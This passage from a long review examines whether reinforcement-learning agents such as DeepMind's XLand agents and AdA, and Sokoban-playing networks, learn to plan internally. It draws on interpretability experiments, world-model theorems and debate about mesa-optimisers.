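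This apparent flexibility follows fairly directly from the network's design, which keeps the goal out of the memory and so leaves little to unlearn. Stooke and colleagues themselves say the design is arguably responsible.

The result also raises doubt about how the agent used its memory. After a minute in a world, an agent that had learned the layout should score higher than one that had just forgotten everything, but the scores show no clear difference. Perhaps the agent remembered little of use, or some confusion from the change cancelled out the benefit of knowing the layout.

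### Playing against earlier versions

The team saved 13 copies of the fifth-generation agent at different points in its training and paired each with every other copy and with itself. These copies had never trained against each other. In hide-and-seek, later copies were better at both hiding and seeking, although the team had kept the full game out of training. They had practised parts of it, because many training games rewarded an agent for seeing another player with a different goal.

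Another test gave the agent a way to avoid conflict. It could put either a purple or a yellow sphere, both equally far away, on the orange floor, while its co-player needed the yellow one on a grey floor. When copies of the agent played against themselves, copies from later in training chose the purple sphere more often, although this did not necessarily earn them more reward. Stooke and colleagues interpret this as a growing tendency to avoid conflict. However, they used only one world, where purple was always the peaceful choice. A growing preference for purple, or for that side of the room, would produce the same result, and the paper reports no test with the spheres swapped.

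The last social test was a version of Chicken, a game in which each player does best by dominating a co-player who gives way, but both get nothing if both try to dominate. Copies of the agent from later in training cooperated more with themselves and dominated copies from early in training more often. The authors suggest that cooperation requires two capable players.

The game's design allows a simpler explanation. A player could dominate only if it saw a yellow pyramid and its co-player did not, and could cooperate only if the co-player saw the pyramid. Both also required certain other objects to be in line of sight of each other. A skilled co-player keeps the pyramid in view, which blocks domination and helps to meet the conditions for cooperation, whatever either player intends. The temptation to dominate was also weaker than in ordinary Chicken, because the higher payoff for dominating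 consisted of two ways to score instead of one, and a player could still earn only one point per step.

### How researchers reacted in 2021

Many readers were impressed. The blogger 1a3orn, in a post quoted by *What I Read* (2021), knew of no other reinforcement-learning agent with this level of generality, and thought the agent was probably much stupider than a mouse but might be the first artificial agent worth comparing to one. The post also criticised the network's built-in handling of options, which it said made the agent's switching between them "much less impressive". It predicted that agents would easily learn to build ramps if their training worlds required them. The prediction may well be right, but learning to build ramps through practice is different from working out how to build one when none is available.

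In *DeepMind*, a post on the forum LessWrong sharing the announcement, Daniel Kokotajlo compared the agent to GPT-1, the small language model two versions before GPT-3. On this view, the agent was a proof of concept, and a few more papers and much more computing power would produce something far more capable. Kokotajlo agreed that the agents seemed to follow fairly simple strategies, but expected them to improve smoothly with larger networks and more varied worlds.

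One reader replied that the agent could recognise success but was less able to find efficient ways to achieve it, because it often seemed to try vaguely relevant things at random. Another thought this undersold the achievement. The agent had learned to try things with the right objects, to do this when it had no better approach, and to stop as soon as something worked, all of which are difficult for trained agents. Both descriptions fit the agent's behaviour in the cube puzzle without requiring that it planned.

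The first reader also pointed out that XLand's physics never changes. Kokotajlo answered that humans and their ancestors evolved under fixed physical laws too. The reader replied that people also learn things about the physical world that evolution did not supply. A Bronze Age blacksmith, for example, had to learn how metals behave, partly from other people. Agents had much less to discover during a game, because XLand's objects behaved in the same few ways throughout training.

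Rohin Shah argued most directly against seeing the agents as planners. Shah worked at DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity in the Alignment Newsletter. As a rough rule, Shah expects a trained network to cope with new values of a feature only if that feature varied a lot in training. An agent that has only fetched yellow pyramids may fail with a green one, while an agent that has fetched pyramids of many colours probably won't. XLand varied both worlds and goals, so its agents could handle new worlds and new goals of the same kind. OpenAI's hide-and-seek project never varied the goal, and its agents adapted poorly to other tasks.

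Shah predicted that XLand agents would fail in environments that did not look very similar to XLand, and with goals that its goal language could not express, such as "move all the pyramids near each other". That example is weak, because three "near" statements are enough to express the goal in a world with one pyramid of each colour. The wider prediction is still reasonable, and the paper has no evidence against it because all its tests took place inside XLand. Shah thought the agents had learned general strategies for a specific class of games, and worried that readers would conclude that the agents could do "general planning".

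Shah's interpretation fits the results better than the idea that the agents were general planners. They generalised well to new combinations of familiar elements, but the successes that looked most like planning have simpler explanations, and the agents failed where planning would have helped most. The paper doesn't rule out limited planning, such as choosing a route to a visible object, because it includes no tests that could have detected it.

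Even if the agents did not plan at all, that would be only weak evidence against the argument from evolution. Readers of Kokotajlo's post estimated that the network had about 3.5 million weights, fewer than the connections between neurons in a fruit fly's brain. They estimated that training took roughly 8 × 10^22 operations, about a billion billion times fewer than Cotra's estimate for evolution.

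## Agents that learn new tasks within minutes, 2023

The XLand agents of 2021 had little to discover during a game and lost their memory when it ended. DeepMind changed both in 2023. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes XLand 2.0, in which each game can have its own hidden rules, and the Adaptive Agent (AdA), which plays the same game several times and keeps its memory between attempts.

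### Hidden rules and repeated trials

XLand 2.0 adds production rules, which turn some objects into others. Each rule has a condition and a list of new objects. Suppose the condition is that a yellow sphere is near a black cube, and the list contains a purple pyramid. When the agent brings the sphere and the cube together, both disappear and a purple pyramid appears.

The agent always receives its goal, which is now a single statement such as "hold a black cube", but it may not receive the rules. The generator can hide a whole rule or every mention of one kind of object in the rules. It can also hide the relation in a condition, so the agent knows which objects matter but not what to do with them.

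To make a game, the generator picks a goal and a chain of one to four rules that the agent must trigger to get the objects it needs. It then adds up to ten irrelevant objects, along with dead-end rules that can turn essential objects into useless ones. An agent that combines everything it finds will often make the game impossible to finish.

Each attempt at a game, called a trial, lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then returns to its starting state, apart from the direction the agent faces, but the agent keeps its memory. In training, the memory reset after one to six trials and the agent got a new game. Unlike the 2021 agents, AdA receives its reward at every step and is told how many trials remain.

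Four of the team's hand-made tasks show why an agent has to learn during a game like this. They have the same world, goal and number of hidden rules, so they look identical at the start. In the first, the agent has to bring together two objects of the same colour. In the second, it has to trigger three rules. The third contains two dead ends. In the fourth, the agent has to destroy a black sphere before it makes a yellow cube, or both will vanish. No fixed routine suits all four, so a good agent has to find out which one it is playing.

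Suppose, in a simpler case, that an agent has five trials and must choose each time between the same two pairs of objects, only one of which works. Without memory it can only guess, and it succeeds 2.5 times on average. If it remembers the result of its first guess, it gets every later trial right and averages 4.5 successes. Gradient descent therefore favours weights that make the agent store what happened and act on it later, a process called meta-reinforcement learning.

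### The puzzle of the disappearing pair

In a test task called Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA has to hold a black cube, but the world has none at first. One hidden rule creates the cube from the right objects, and another destroys objects that the agent needs. The agent also cannot climb back up some drops, and it sees only part of the world at once.

In the first trial or two, AdA tries different combinations and finds either the cube or the dead end. If the wrong pair disappears, that trial is lost, but AdA remembers it when the world resets and can try something else. Once it has made the cube, it collects the right objects more efficiently in later trials, which leaves more time to hold the cube and earn reward. With eight trials, its score in the last one is close to that of a copy of AdA that the team trained further on the test tasks.

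The AdA team calls the early behaviour "hypothesis-driven exploration". An agent could produce much the same pattern just by trying new combinations, avoiding any that made things vanish, and repeating whatever earned a reward. It would need a good memory for this, but it wouldn't need to predict what a combination will do.

### Training and results

The single-player AdA has 353 million weights, about a hundred times as many as readers estimated for the 2021 agent. It trained for 100 billion steps, or roughly 420 years of simulated play, on tasks from a pool of 25 billion, made by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. Training took five weeks on 64 of Google's specialised chips, including one week to train a smaller teacher, which AdA imitated for its first 4 billion steps. AdA was still improving when the team stopped training it.

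AdA learns a great deal within a lifetime, which makes it closer to natural evolution than the 2021 agents were. It is further away in other ways, because the team dropped population-based training and AdA has no rivals. It plays either alone or with a partner that has the same goal.

The team tested AdA on 1,000 tasks that were not in its training pool. Each score was AdA's reward in the last trial divided by the best reward the further-trained copy achieved, so a score of 1 does not mean perfect play. AdA improved with more trials on over 80% of the tasks. The biggest gain came from the second trial. Scores kept rising up to 13 trials, although AdA had never had more than six in training. A smaller version that trained with up to 24 trials and a longer memory kept improving for more than half an hour.

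The weights were fixed during these tests, so the improvement must have come from what AdA held in memory. AdA also did as well on a single attempt as an agent trained only on single attempts.

### The comparison with people

For the human comparison, 100 people played 30 hand-made probe tasks after practising on 23 others. Each person played each task only once, with one, two, three, five or eight trials, because people would remember a task they had already played. On the median task, AdA's score rose with additional trials at least as steeply as the people's scores. The claim that AdA adapts on a "human timescale" is based on this result.

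The comparison has several weaknesses:

- The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. The team also compared each group with its own best score to allow for this, but that shows only how fast each group improved and not which played better.
- The conditions differed. People saw a sharper picture than AdA and had unlimited time to read the goal and any visible rules before each trial.
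- The team used results on the hand-made tasks to choose AdA's training settings. AdA never trained on these tasks, but they were not a completely independent test.
- AdA had hundreds of simulated years of practice in XLand, whereas the players had 23 tasks and a lifetime in the real world. The result is about how fast each used new information, and not about how much experience each needed to get that far.

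AdA solved some tasks that people did not, including one where it had to combine eight small objects on a plateau without knocking any off. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of the controls. People solved a few tasks that AdA could not, and one of these, Spacer Tool, closely resembles the ledge room. The player has to bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it, so the player has to push them with another object.

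According to the AdA team, situations like this are extremely rare in XLand, but an agent that could work out the effects of pushing one object with another should still cope. AdA failed even after the team filled its memory with a person's successful attempt, and the copy trained further on the hand-made tasks failed too. Not thinking of the idea therefore can't be the whole problem. AdA may have been unable to carry out the pushing, in which case its failure is little evidence about its ability to plan.

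Demonstrations helped AdA on easier tasks. When a trained teacher controlled the first trial, AdA often followed short routes correctly afterwards, and it could copy solutions that used one or two rules. With three or more rules, it tended to remember only some of them. AdA had never trained with demonstrations, so this is a small, unplanned case of one agent picking up behaviour that another had learned.

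### What helped the agent adapt

The team varied one part of the method at a time to see which parts mattered.

| Part of the method | What the team compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A plain recurrent network, the same with attention, and a Transformer-XL | The plain network failed to adapt, attention recovered most of the gap, and the Transformer-XL did best |
| Curriculum | Random tasks, a filter like the one in XLand, and replay of tasks with high estimated regret | Both curricula did much better than random tasks, and replay did best, especially with many trials |
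| Model size | 6 million to 265 million weights in the Transformer | Larger networks did better, especially with more trials |
| Task pool | 200 million tasks and 25 billion tasks | The larger pool gave better results, and larger networks benefited more |

The type of memory matters because a plain recurrent network compresses everything that has happened into one summary, which it rewrites at every step, so it can easily lose a detail from three trials ago. Attention lets a network retrieve the relevant moments from those it has stored. AdA's standard memory could reach back 1,800 steps, the length of six 40-second trials.

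Larger networks did not always perform better. When the team gave every size the same amount of computation, networks with about 57 million Transformer weights did best, although inefficient code may have held back the larger ones. The largest network also needed a teacher, without which it did much worse than a network less than a tenth of its size.

A large task pool also helps less if the tasks are too alike. In another experiment, the team replaced thousands of world layouts with one empty room and 5,000 starting arrangements of objects, which kept the number of tasks about the same. Performance in the empty room began to fall once networks had more than 42 million Transformer weights, while performance with varied layouts was still rising at 75 million. The two groups had different teachers, so layout may not be the only cause. The result still fits the objection to the model from Hubinger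 and colleagues that only distinct problems should count as variety.

### Does AdA look ahead when it acts?

AdA's training algorithm includes a predictive model, which does not by itself mean that AdA plans. At each moment, the model covers the next four steps, or about half a second. It predicts the agent's reward, how much more reward will follow, and which actions the agent is likely to take, but not where objects will be.

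Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues introduced this algorithm in *Muesli* (2021). During training, it uses the model to look one step ahead and estimate how good each action would be, then adjusts the weights to make the better actions more likely. When the agent acts, its network outputs a probability for each action without using the model to compare them. MuZero, an earlier DeepMind program, searches a tree of possible continuations before each move. Hessel and colleagues found that Muesli matched MuZero on 57 Atari games without this search, so a high score in such games is not evidence that an agent looks ahead when it acts.

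The supplied model therefore does not make AdA a planner. AdA's Transformer could still have learned to compare courses of action by itself, but checking this would require examining the network's internal activity.

Suppose an agent can collect a guaranteed 10 points in every trial, or give them up once to look for something that might be worth 30 points in every later trial. It should take the 10 points if only one trial is left, but it should probably explore if eight are left. AdA is given the number of trials, so a behavioural test compared its first-trial scores when it had one trial and when it had eight, and found them almost identical.

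AdA apparently did not give up early reward to learn something useful for later. This is only weak evidence against planning, because exploring in XLand may rarely require giving up reward. An agent there usually has none to lose until it has solved the puzzle. The team also suggests that training may have discouraged AdA from giving up early reward, since it learned from the rewards in every trial and gave later rewards less weight.

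### A learner inside the learner

Researchers had already argued about what it means for a trained network to learn. In 2018 Matt Botvinick's group at DeepMind described a recurrent network it had trained by reinforcement learning on series of related choices. In one series, the network chose between two images whose chances of giving a reward changed over time. After the group fixed the weights, the network's choices continued to improve with experience. In an interview, Botvinick described this as one learning algorithm giving rise to another. The group thought this would happen whenever a system with memory is trained by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks.

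The group proposed that brains work in a similar way, with dopamine slowly training the prefrontal cortex, whose activity then carries out a second, faster kind of learning. Evolution would then have produced a brain that learns at two levels.

In 2020 a writer on LessWrong took these results as tentative evidence that mesa-optimisers appear easily, since nobody had set out to build a second learner. Rohin Shah replied that the results followed from basic theory. If an agent can't see which image gives a reward, its best policy has to depend on what happened when it tried them. It looks at its past rewards before it chooses, just as an agent playing Pong looks at the ball before it moves. Shah accepted that this could be called a learning algorithm, but thought the paper was almost no evidence that the weights contained a search.

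Another reader gave a rule that would work, which was to usually pick the image with the best rewards over the last ten tries and occasionally pick one at random. Gwern Branwen answered that this rule is not optimal, and that research on similar networks suggests they do something closer to keeping a running estimate of which situation they are in. Hubinger agreed with Shah that the results were neither new nor evidence about the network's internal structure.

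Others still thought the results mattered for safety. A follow-up post argued that an inner learner is more worrying than a fixed set of habits, because it can adapt to new situations and produce behaviour that nobody saw in training. It added that learning is a matter of degree. A forecaster needs only one rule if rain always lasts two days, but has to work out which pattern currently holds if the patterns keep changing. With enough patterns, a general method of learning may be simpler than a list of all of them.

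AdA is somewhere in the middle of this range. It has to discover things that its weights can't contain, such as which pair makes the cube in this game. But XLand 2.0 has only four shapes, three colours and a few relations, and every rule removes some objects and may add others. AdA could know all this from training, so it only has to identify a set of rules from a familiar family, not learn a new kind of rule. Shah's argument also applies to AdA, because its designers gave it memory and repeated trials so that it would learn. The achievement was making this work in such a large and varied world.

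Descriptions of such agents can make them sound more like mesa-optimisers than the evidence supports. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025), for example, describes meta-reinforcement learning as training an agent "to internalize optimization strategies within its policy". Hubinger and colleagues require a mesa-optimiser to search internally for options that serve its own objective. A planner produced by training does this, but an inner learner qualifies only if it learns by that kind of search, for example by comparing several strategies internally before choosing one. An agent that tries pairs in the world and repeats what worked is also searching, but it does so by acting and need not compare anything internally.

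AdA clearly contains an inner learner, in the sense that its behaviour improves while its weights stay fixed. The experiments do not show that it contains an inner planner or whether the learner works by internal search, so they do not settle whether AdA is a mesa-optimiser.

### Tests in open-source worlds

DeepMind has not released XLand's code, so other researchers have had to build their own worlds. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) recreated the main idea on a flat grid that runs at millions of steps per second. The agent carries objects between squares, and hidden rules transform the objects. In the main experiments the goal was also hidden, which makes the tasks harder than AdA's in that respect.

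Nikulin and colleagues trained a simple agent on up to a million sets of rules and goals, then gave it 25 trials at each of 4,096 test tasks. It stayed far from optimal, even after a trillion training steps on the most varied set, ten times as many as AdA had. The agent used a plain recurrent memory, the type that also failed in DeepMind's tests of AdA, so the result doesn't contradict DeepMind's but suggests that more experience can't make up for a poor memory.

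The same team also tested whether agents could handle kinds of goals they had never seen in training. Performance dropped sharply, even on the simplest set of tasks. AdA's main test did not measure this, because its 1,000 test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks.

Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tried a different kind of variety in *Kinetix*, a two-dimensional world whose tens of millions of random levels contain shapes, joints, motors and thrusters in any arrangement. A level might contain a car, a walking robot or a pinball table. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. The agent can see everything, so it needs no memory, and the experiment tests general skill but not learning during a task.

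After 5 billion steps, agents solved most of the small hand-made levels at the first attempt, some of the medium ones, and few of the large ones. In one large level, a car has to back away from its target to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained only on this level for a billion steps never reached the target. The general agent, which had never seen the level, succeeded about 5% of the time, and reliably after a little extra training.

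When the agent backed away from a target in order to reach it, it may not have been planning ahead. It may simply have learned to move vehicles back and forth, since a planner that understood the ramp should succeed more than once in twenty attempts. The few successes were still useful because they gave further training something to build on. Matthews and colleagues stress that this behavior was rare, and saw it on only two of 74 hand-made levels.

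Replaying levels with high estimated regret helped AdA considerably, but in early Kinetix experiments it was no better than choosing levels at random. Matthews and colleagues instead chose levels that the agent sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Rutherford and colleagues found that estimates of regret are often poor, so a curriculum that works in one world may not work in another.

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) applies repeated trials to language models. The model trains on games such as Minesweeper and blackjack, and its test games include Mastermind and mazes. The test games differ from the training games in their rules, what the player sees and which strategies work, so they test learning more widely than new combinations of XLand's rules do. However, the model has already learned from human text.

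Variety can also hinder learning when training continues for a long time. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) trained one network on ten different sets of Kinetix levels in turn, with between one and 65,536 levels in each set. Greater variety helped skills transfer but made it harder for the network to keep learning. If this holds in other worlds, two of the evolutionary conditions, varied problems and long duration, may conflict within a single network.

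Starting again with a new network may avoid the conflict. In AdA's experiments, as in the first XLand, a new network that began by imitating an old one did better than the old one did with further training.

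## The search for plans inside trained agents, 2019 to 2026

The clearest evidence that training can produce a planner comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. Researchers have looked inside networks that play it and found plans. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level impossible. The game is far narrower than XLand, with one goal, one set of rules and no rivals.

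### A network with no planner built in

*An investigation of model-free planning* describes how a DeepMind team trained agents on up to 900,000 computer-generated Sokoban levels. "Model-free" means that the agent has no explicit model of the game for trying out moves. Earlier teams had built networks with parts that mirrored a search tree or a simulation, and used training to fill in the details. DeepMind's network, called DRC, had no such parts. Its memory is a grid that matches the board and holds a set of numbers for each square. Each round of computation updates a square's numbers using those of nearby squares. The standard version has three layers and runs through them three times before every move.

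The team judged planning by behaviour, expecting a planner to cope with unfamiliar layouts, learn from fairly few examples, and do better with more time to think.

After a billion training steps, the DRC network solved 99% of levels it had never seen. Three networks with built-in planning structures solved 84%, 57% and 56%. But a large network with no memory solved 96%, so a high score is not enough to tell how a network finds its moves.

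The network also needed fairly few levels to generalize. When it trained on 10,000, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels, compared with 33.5 points for a smaller version. Networks that trained on just 1,000 levels did worse even on the levels they had trained on. The team thinks a large set acts as a natural curriculum, because it includes easier levels that prepare the agent for harder ones.

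To test whether extra thinking time helped, the team made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The agents then solved about 5% more of a harder set of levels, although neither the board nor their weights had changed. An ordinary recurrent network without the grid-shaped memory did not improve. This is the team's strongest behavioural evidence, because a rule that maps the board straight to a move would not benefit from extra time. It is still not conclusive, since information about one corner of the board may only need several rounds of computation to reach the opposite corner.

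### Reading the plan off the board

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC network for 250 million steps and looked for plans in its memory. They guessed that such a network would plan square by square, so for each square they asked whether the agent would later step onto it, and if so from which side, and whether the agent would later push a box off it, and if so in which direction. The answer to each question is up, down, left, right or never. The answers depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after the level had ended.

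They then trained simple read-outs to predict the answers from the network's memory. Each read-out received only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square and had 160 adjustable numbers of its own, too few to solve the puzzle by itself. Read-outs that received the picture of the board instead did far worse, so the information came from the network's own computation.

When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network often had a complete solution early in the level. In one handmade level, the arrows at first showed a box going down a short corridor to the nearest target. That route would have failed because the box would have blocked the corridor, stopping the agent from getting behind it to push it round the corner. Over the next few rounds of computation, the arrows switched to a longer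 route that worked, so the network had apparently corrected its plan before acting on it.

The network extended routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they met, as in a two-way search. It also extended several routes at the same time. Two-way search can greatly reduce the number of sequences to consider. If a puzzle offers three choices at each of ten steps, searching from one end means considering up to 3^10, or 59,049, sequences, while searching five steps from each end means considering up to 2 × 3^5, or 486.

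Bush and colleagues also made the agent wait for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation. During the wait, the arrows became steadily better predictions of the agent's later actions. DeepMind had studied extra thinking time only through behaviour, and this result connects it to a visible improvement in the plan.

The arrows could predict behaviour without playing any part in choosing moves. To check, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one, and edited the agent's memory as it played. They added the pattern that the read-out associates with "never" to squares along the short route, and the pattern for an arrow leading into the long route at its start. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of similar strength. The ranges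 below cover the network's three layers.

| What the researchers edited | Success with the read-out's patterns | Success with random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

Among copies of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training, those with more accurate arrows also gained more from extra thinking time, so the two developed together.

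These results meet all three of Bush and colleagues' requirements for planning. The evidence that plans guide behaviour is the strongest, because it comes from controlled experiments on 200 levels of each kind (25 designs, rotated and mirrored). The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it rests mainly on examples like the corridor.

### Walking in circles to gain time

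*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes another DRC network, studied at the research organisation FAR.AI. The two projects shared an author, so they were not fully independent. The FAR.AI network has about 1.3 million weights, and a read-out could predict its box pushes 50 steps ahead with at least 90% accuracy.

This team also edited the network's memory, but on difficult standard levels instead of handmade ones. Changing the arrow for a box changed the push as intended in 49% of cases. The figure rose to 82% when the team tried every alternative direction and accepted any that did not obviously ruin the level. Changing the arrow for the agent's path worked in only 7%, or 21% by the looser standard. Bush and colleagues had succeeded at least 90% of the time.

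The difference probably comes from the levels, since in the handmade ones the agent had a long walk before it reached any boxes. The FAR.AI team later found that the arrows for the agent's path control its movement only when it is not pushing a box. On ordinary levels it is often pushing one, and the box's arrows then control its movement.

The most striking result in the 2024 paper concerns a habit that looks like a mistake. The agent sometimes walks in a circle and returns to where it started without touching a box, although every step costs it a small amount of reward. Most of these loops begin within the first five steps of a level. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the agent walks in circles to give itself time to think, and they have several kinds of evidence:

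- Plans were worse than usual when a loop began, and improved about 60% faster per step during loops than at comparable moments outside them.
- When the team made the agent wait for six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early loops disappeared.
- When the team replaced a loop with the same number of waiting steps, the agent usually carried on as it would have done after the loop. In at least 60% of levels it followed the same path for 30 steps or more.
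- When the team trained new networks with a "do nothing" action that cost less than moving, the agents used it in place of many of the loops.

The extra time prevents hasty moves. Without it, on levels that the agent could solve only after waiting, the agent pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. A delay that changes nothing on the board would waste time for almost any heuristic policy, so the agent's pausing is better behavioural evidence of planning than the original gain from waiting. The pausing also arose without instruction, since training rewarded only solving levels quickly.

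### How a route grows

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the planning process in the same network to particular weights. The network's memory has 96 channels, each storing one number per square, and the team found that 59 of them hold routes. For example, a high number in a "right" channel means a box on that square will move right.

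To test this, the team erased what those 59 channels had stored from the previous step, so that the network had to recompute their contents from the current board. The share of levels it solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 of the 59 route channels, chosen at random, still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference in the number of channels does not fully explain the gap.

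The routes develop in four ways:

1. Some weights respond to boxes, targets and the agent by placing the first arrows beside them.
2. Other weights copy an arrow onto the next square in the same direction. Weaker ones turn a corner, so a route tends to go straight until something stops it.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase its last few steps. An alternative can then take its place.
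4. Where two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left.

The team checked the last of these on a level with two equally good routes. Both appeared at first, then one became slightly stronger and the other vanished. When the researchers deleted the weights that connect the two directions, both routes remained. They found the same main components in four other networks that they had trained separately. They also got a network trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level by making its route-copying weights 1.4 times stronger.

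Researchers have disagreed about whether this process counts as search. In 2024, the FAR.AI team concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not produce several plans, evaluate them and choose the one with the highest value. The team had found no record of a value for each plan. The thinking time a level needed was also unrelated to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. Bush and colleagues, by contrast, interpreted the process as a search in which the network evaluates its plans.

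The 2025 analysis partly reconciles these views. The network holds competing routes at the same time, but it chooses between them piece by piece rather than scoring complete plans. It usually picks the shorter of two routes because that one connects to the target sooner. The route channels do not track the number of steps, although each step reduces the reward.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimisers which act in a world exist, and that this network is one. The network closely resembles the maze path-finder that Hubinger and colleagues treated as a learned search, though someone who thinks an optimiser must explicitly score each complete option could still object. Whether or not it counts as an optimiser, the network plans, because before it moves it works out where pushes would lead and drops routes that fail.

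### A theorem about what capable agents must know

All this work started from a particular network. *General agents contain world models* starts from an agent's performance and proves what the agent must know, whatever its design. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
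- The agent sees the whole state and does not act at random.
- Goals are lists of steps to complete in order, or a choice between several such lists. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest list.
- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The number δ is the failure rate. If it is 0.04 and a perfect agent would succeed half the time, this agent must succeed at least 48% of the time.

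The proof shows how an outsider could extract the agent's knowledge by offering it choices. Suppose pulling a lever opens a hatch with probability 0.7, and the outsider does not know this number. The agent has to press button A or button B and then pull the lever ten times. It succeeds if it pressed A and the hatch opens at most k times, or if it pressed B and the hatch opens more than k times.

When k is 6, a perfect agent presses B, because the hatch opens more than six times with probability 0.65. When k is 7, it presses A, because the hatch opens at most seven times with probability 0.62. The outsider sees the agent switch at 7 out of 10 and estimates the hatch's chance of opening on each try as 0.7. Repeating this for every action and outcome gives a complete model of the environment from the agent's choices alone.

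An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, and a limited number of pulls gives only a rough estimate. If the true probability is P, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.04 and a depth of 10, the numerator is 0.5 and the denominator is 9 × 0.96, or 8.64. The error is therefore at most √(0.5 / 8.64), or about 0.24.

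| Goal depth | Largest possible error | Range of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.26 to 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.48 to 0.52 |

An agent that handles only shallow goals may therefore know little, but handling deep goals requires a lot of knowledge, even if the agent often fails. With a failure rate of 0.9 at depth 1,000, the error is still at most 0.07. Rare events are an exception. If an event happens once in 1,000 attempts, the error at depth 100 and a failure rate of 0.04 can be more than four times the event's probability, so the agent need not know how likely the event is.

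The theorem applies only to agents that do well on every goal, which is a strict requirement. The researchers therefore also tested agents that failed completely at some goals, using a small random environment with 20 states and five actions. The theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents, but the method still recovered a fairly accurate model on average, and the model became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

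*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* removes two of the assumptions. The agent may act partly at random, as most trained agents do, if its failure rate is below one half, but the guarantee is then weaker. For the same probability of 0.5 and failure rate of 0.04, the largest possible error at depth 101 is about 0.12 instead of 0.07. The agent also need not observe the whole state. Even in a world where every state looks the same, the goals still refer to the true state, so a good agent must encode how likely the hatch is to open even if it never observes the hatch. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, the best agent in such a world would need no world model.

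### Knowledge that an agent may not use

Neither theorem shows that the agent plans. If training had filled a table with the correct first button for every value of k, an outsider could work out the hatch's probability from the table, but the agent would only be looking up entries. In the proof for partly visible worlds, the best agent makes one informed choice at the start and then moves at random until it happens to do what the goal requires.

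No real network could store a separate answer for every deep goal, because the number of possible goals grows far too quickly with depth. It would have to calculate its answers, and planning is one way to do that. This argument from brevity makes planning more likely but doesn't prove that it happens. Researchers found more direct evidence in the Sokoban network, where the weights that extend a route contain information about where a push moves a box, and the network uses those weights when it chooses its moves.

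The theorem also bears on why animals evolved world models. Some theories credit social life, because it requires animals to predict their companions and rivals. *General agents contain world models* points out that its goals involve only simple choices about where to go in a world with no other agents. If animals had to get such choices right the first time because mistakes were fatal, successful ones would have needed world models even without a social life. Rivals therefore look less essential, though the theorem does not show that selection could have produced such animals without rivals.

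### Why the theorem does not settle the question for XLand

XLand's goals are a little like the theorem's because both offer a choice between several options, but XLand's agents do not meet the theorem's conditions, for three main reasons.

XLand's goals describe a single moment, with no order of steps, so their depth is 1. At that depth the formula divides by zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Depth counts only the steps listed in the goal, so putting a pyramid on an upper floor has depth 1 even if the agent needs a long series of actions to do it.

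The agents' failure rate is also unknown. Stooke and colleagues compared most scores with those of other agents, but the theorem defines failure relative to perfect play. Their final agent never scored in six of the 42 hand-made tasks. If an agent always fails at even one goal that a perfect agent could achieve, its failure rate over the full set is 1 and the theorem's guarantee no longer holds. The experiment with 20 states suggests that good average performance may be enough in practice, but nobody has proved this for a world like XLand.

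The third problem is that the theorem requires every state to remain reachable, and some changes in these worlds are irreversible. An agent that falls into a chasm in the hand-made tasks cannot get out, and AdA can destroy objects it needs for the rest of a trial. Sokoban also breaks this condition, because a box pushed into a corner cannot be moved out, so the theorem cannot explain why the Sokoban network has a world model.

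The agents' limited view is less of an obstacle, because the 2026 extension covers goals that, like XLand's, refer to the real positions of objects.

XLand agents may still have world models. An agent may know how its world works but fail because it uses that knowledge badly. Read-outs could find knowledge that a performance test would miss.

### A narrow puzzle and a wide task space

The best evidence of learned planning therefore comes from one puzzle, Sokoban, and not from the widest task space, where the argument from diversity might have led people to expect it. One likely reason is that a hasty move in Sokoban can make the puzzle unsolvable. Agents could escape from every area of XLand's training worlds, so they could throw objects around until something worked. A Sokoban agent that moved boxes this way would soon push one into a corner and be unable to get it out.

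Sokoban also fits the argument from brevity, because its rules stay the same while its layouts vary widely. But it lacks most of the evolutionary conditions. The agent has no rivals, the kind of problem never changes, and nothing the agent learns in one level carries over to the next unless training changes its weights. A planner of this kind can evidently develop without those conditions. They may still matter for generality, since the Sokoban network plans only how to push boxes, whereas people can plan almost anything.

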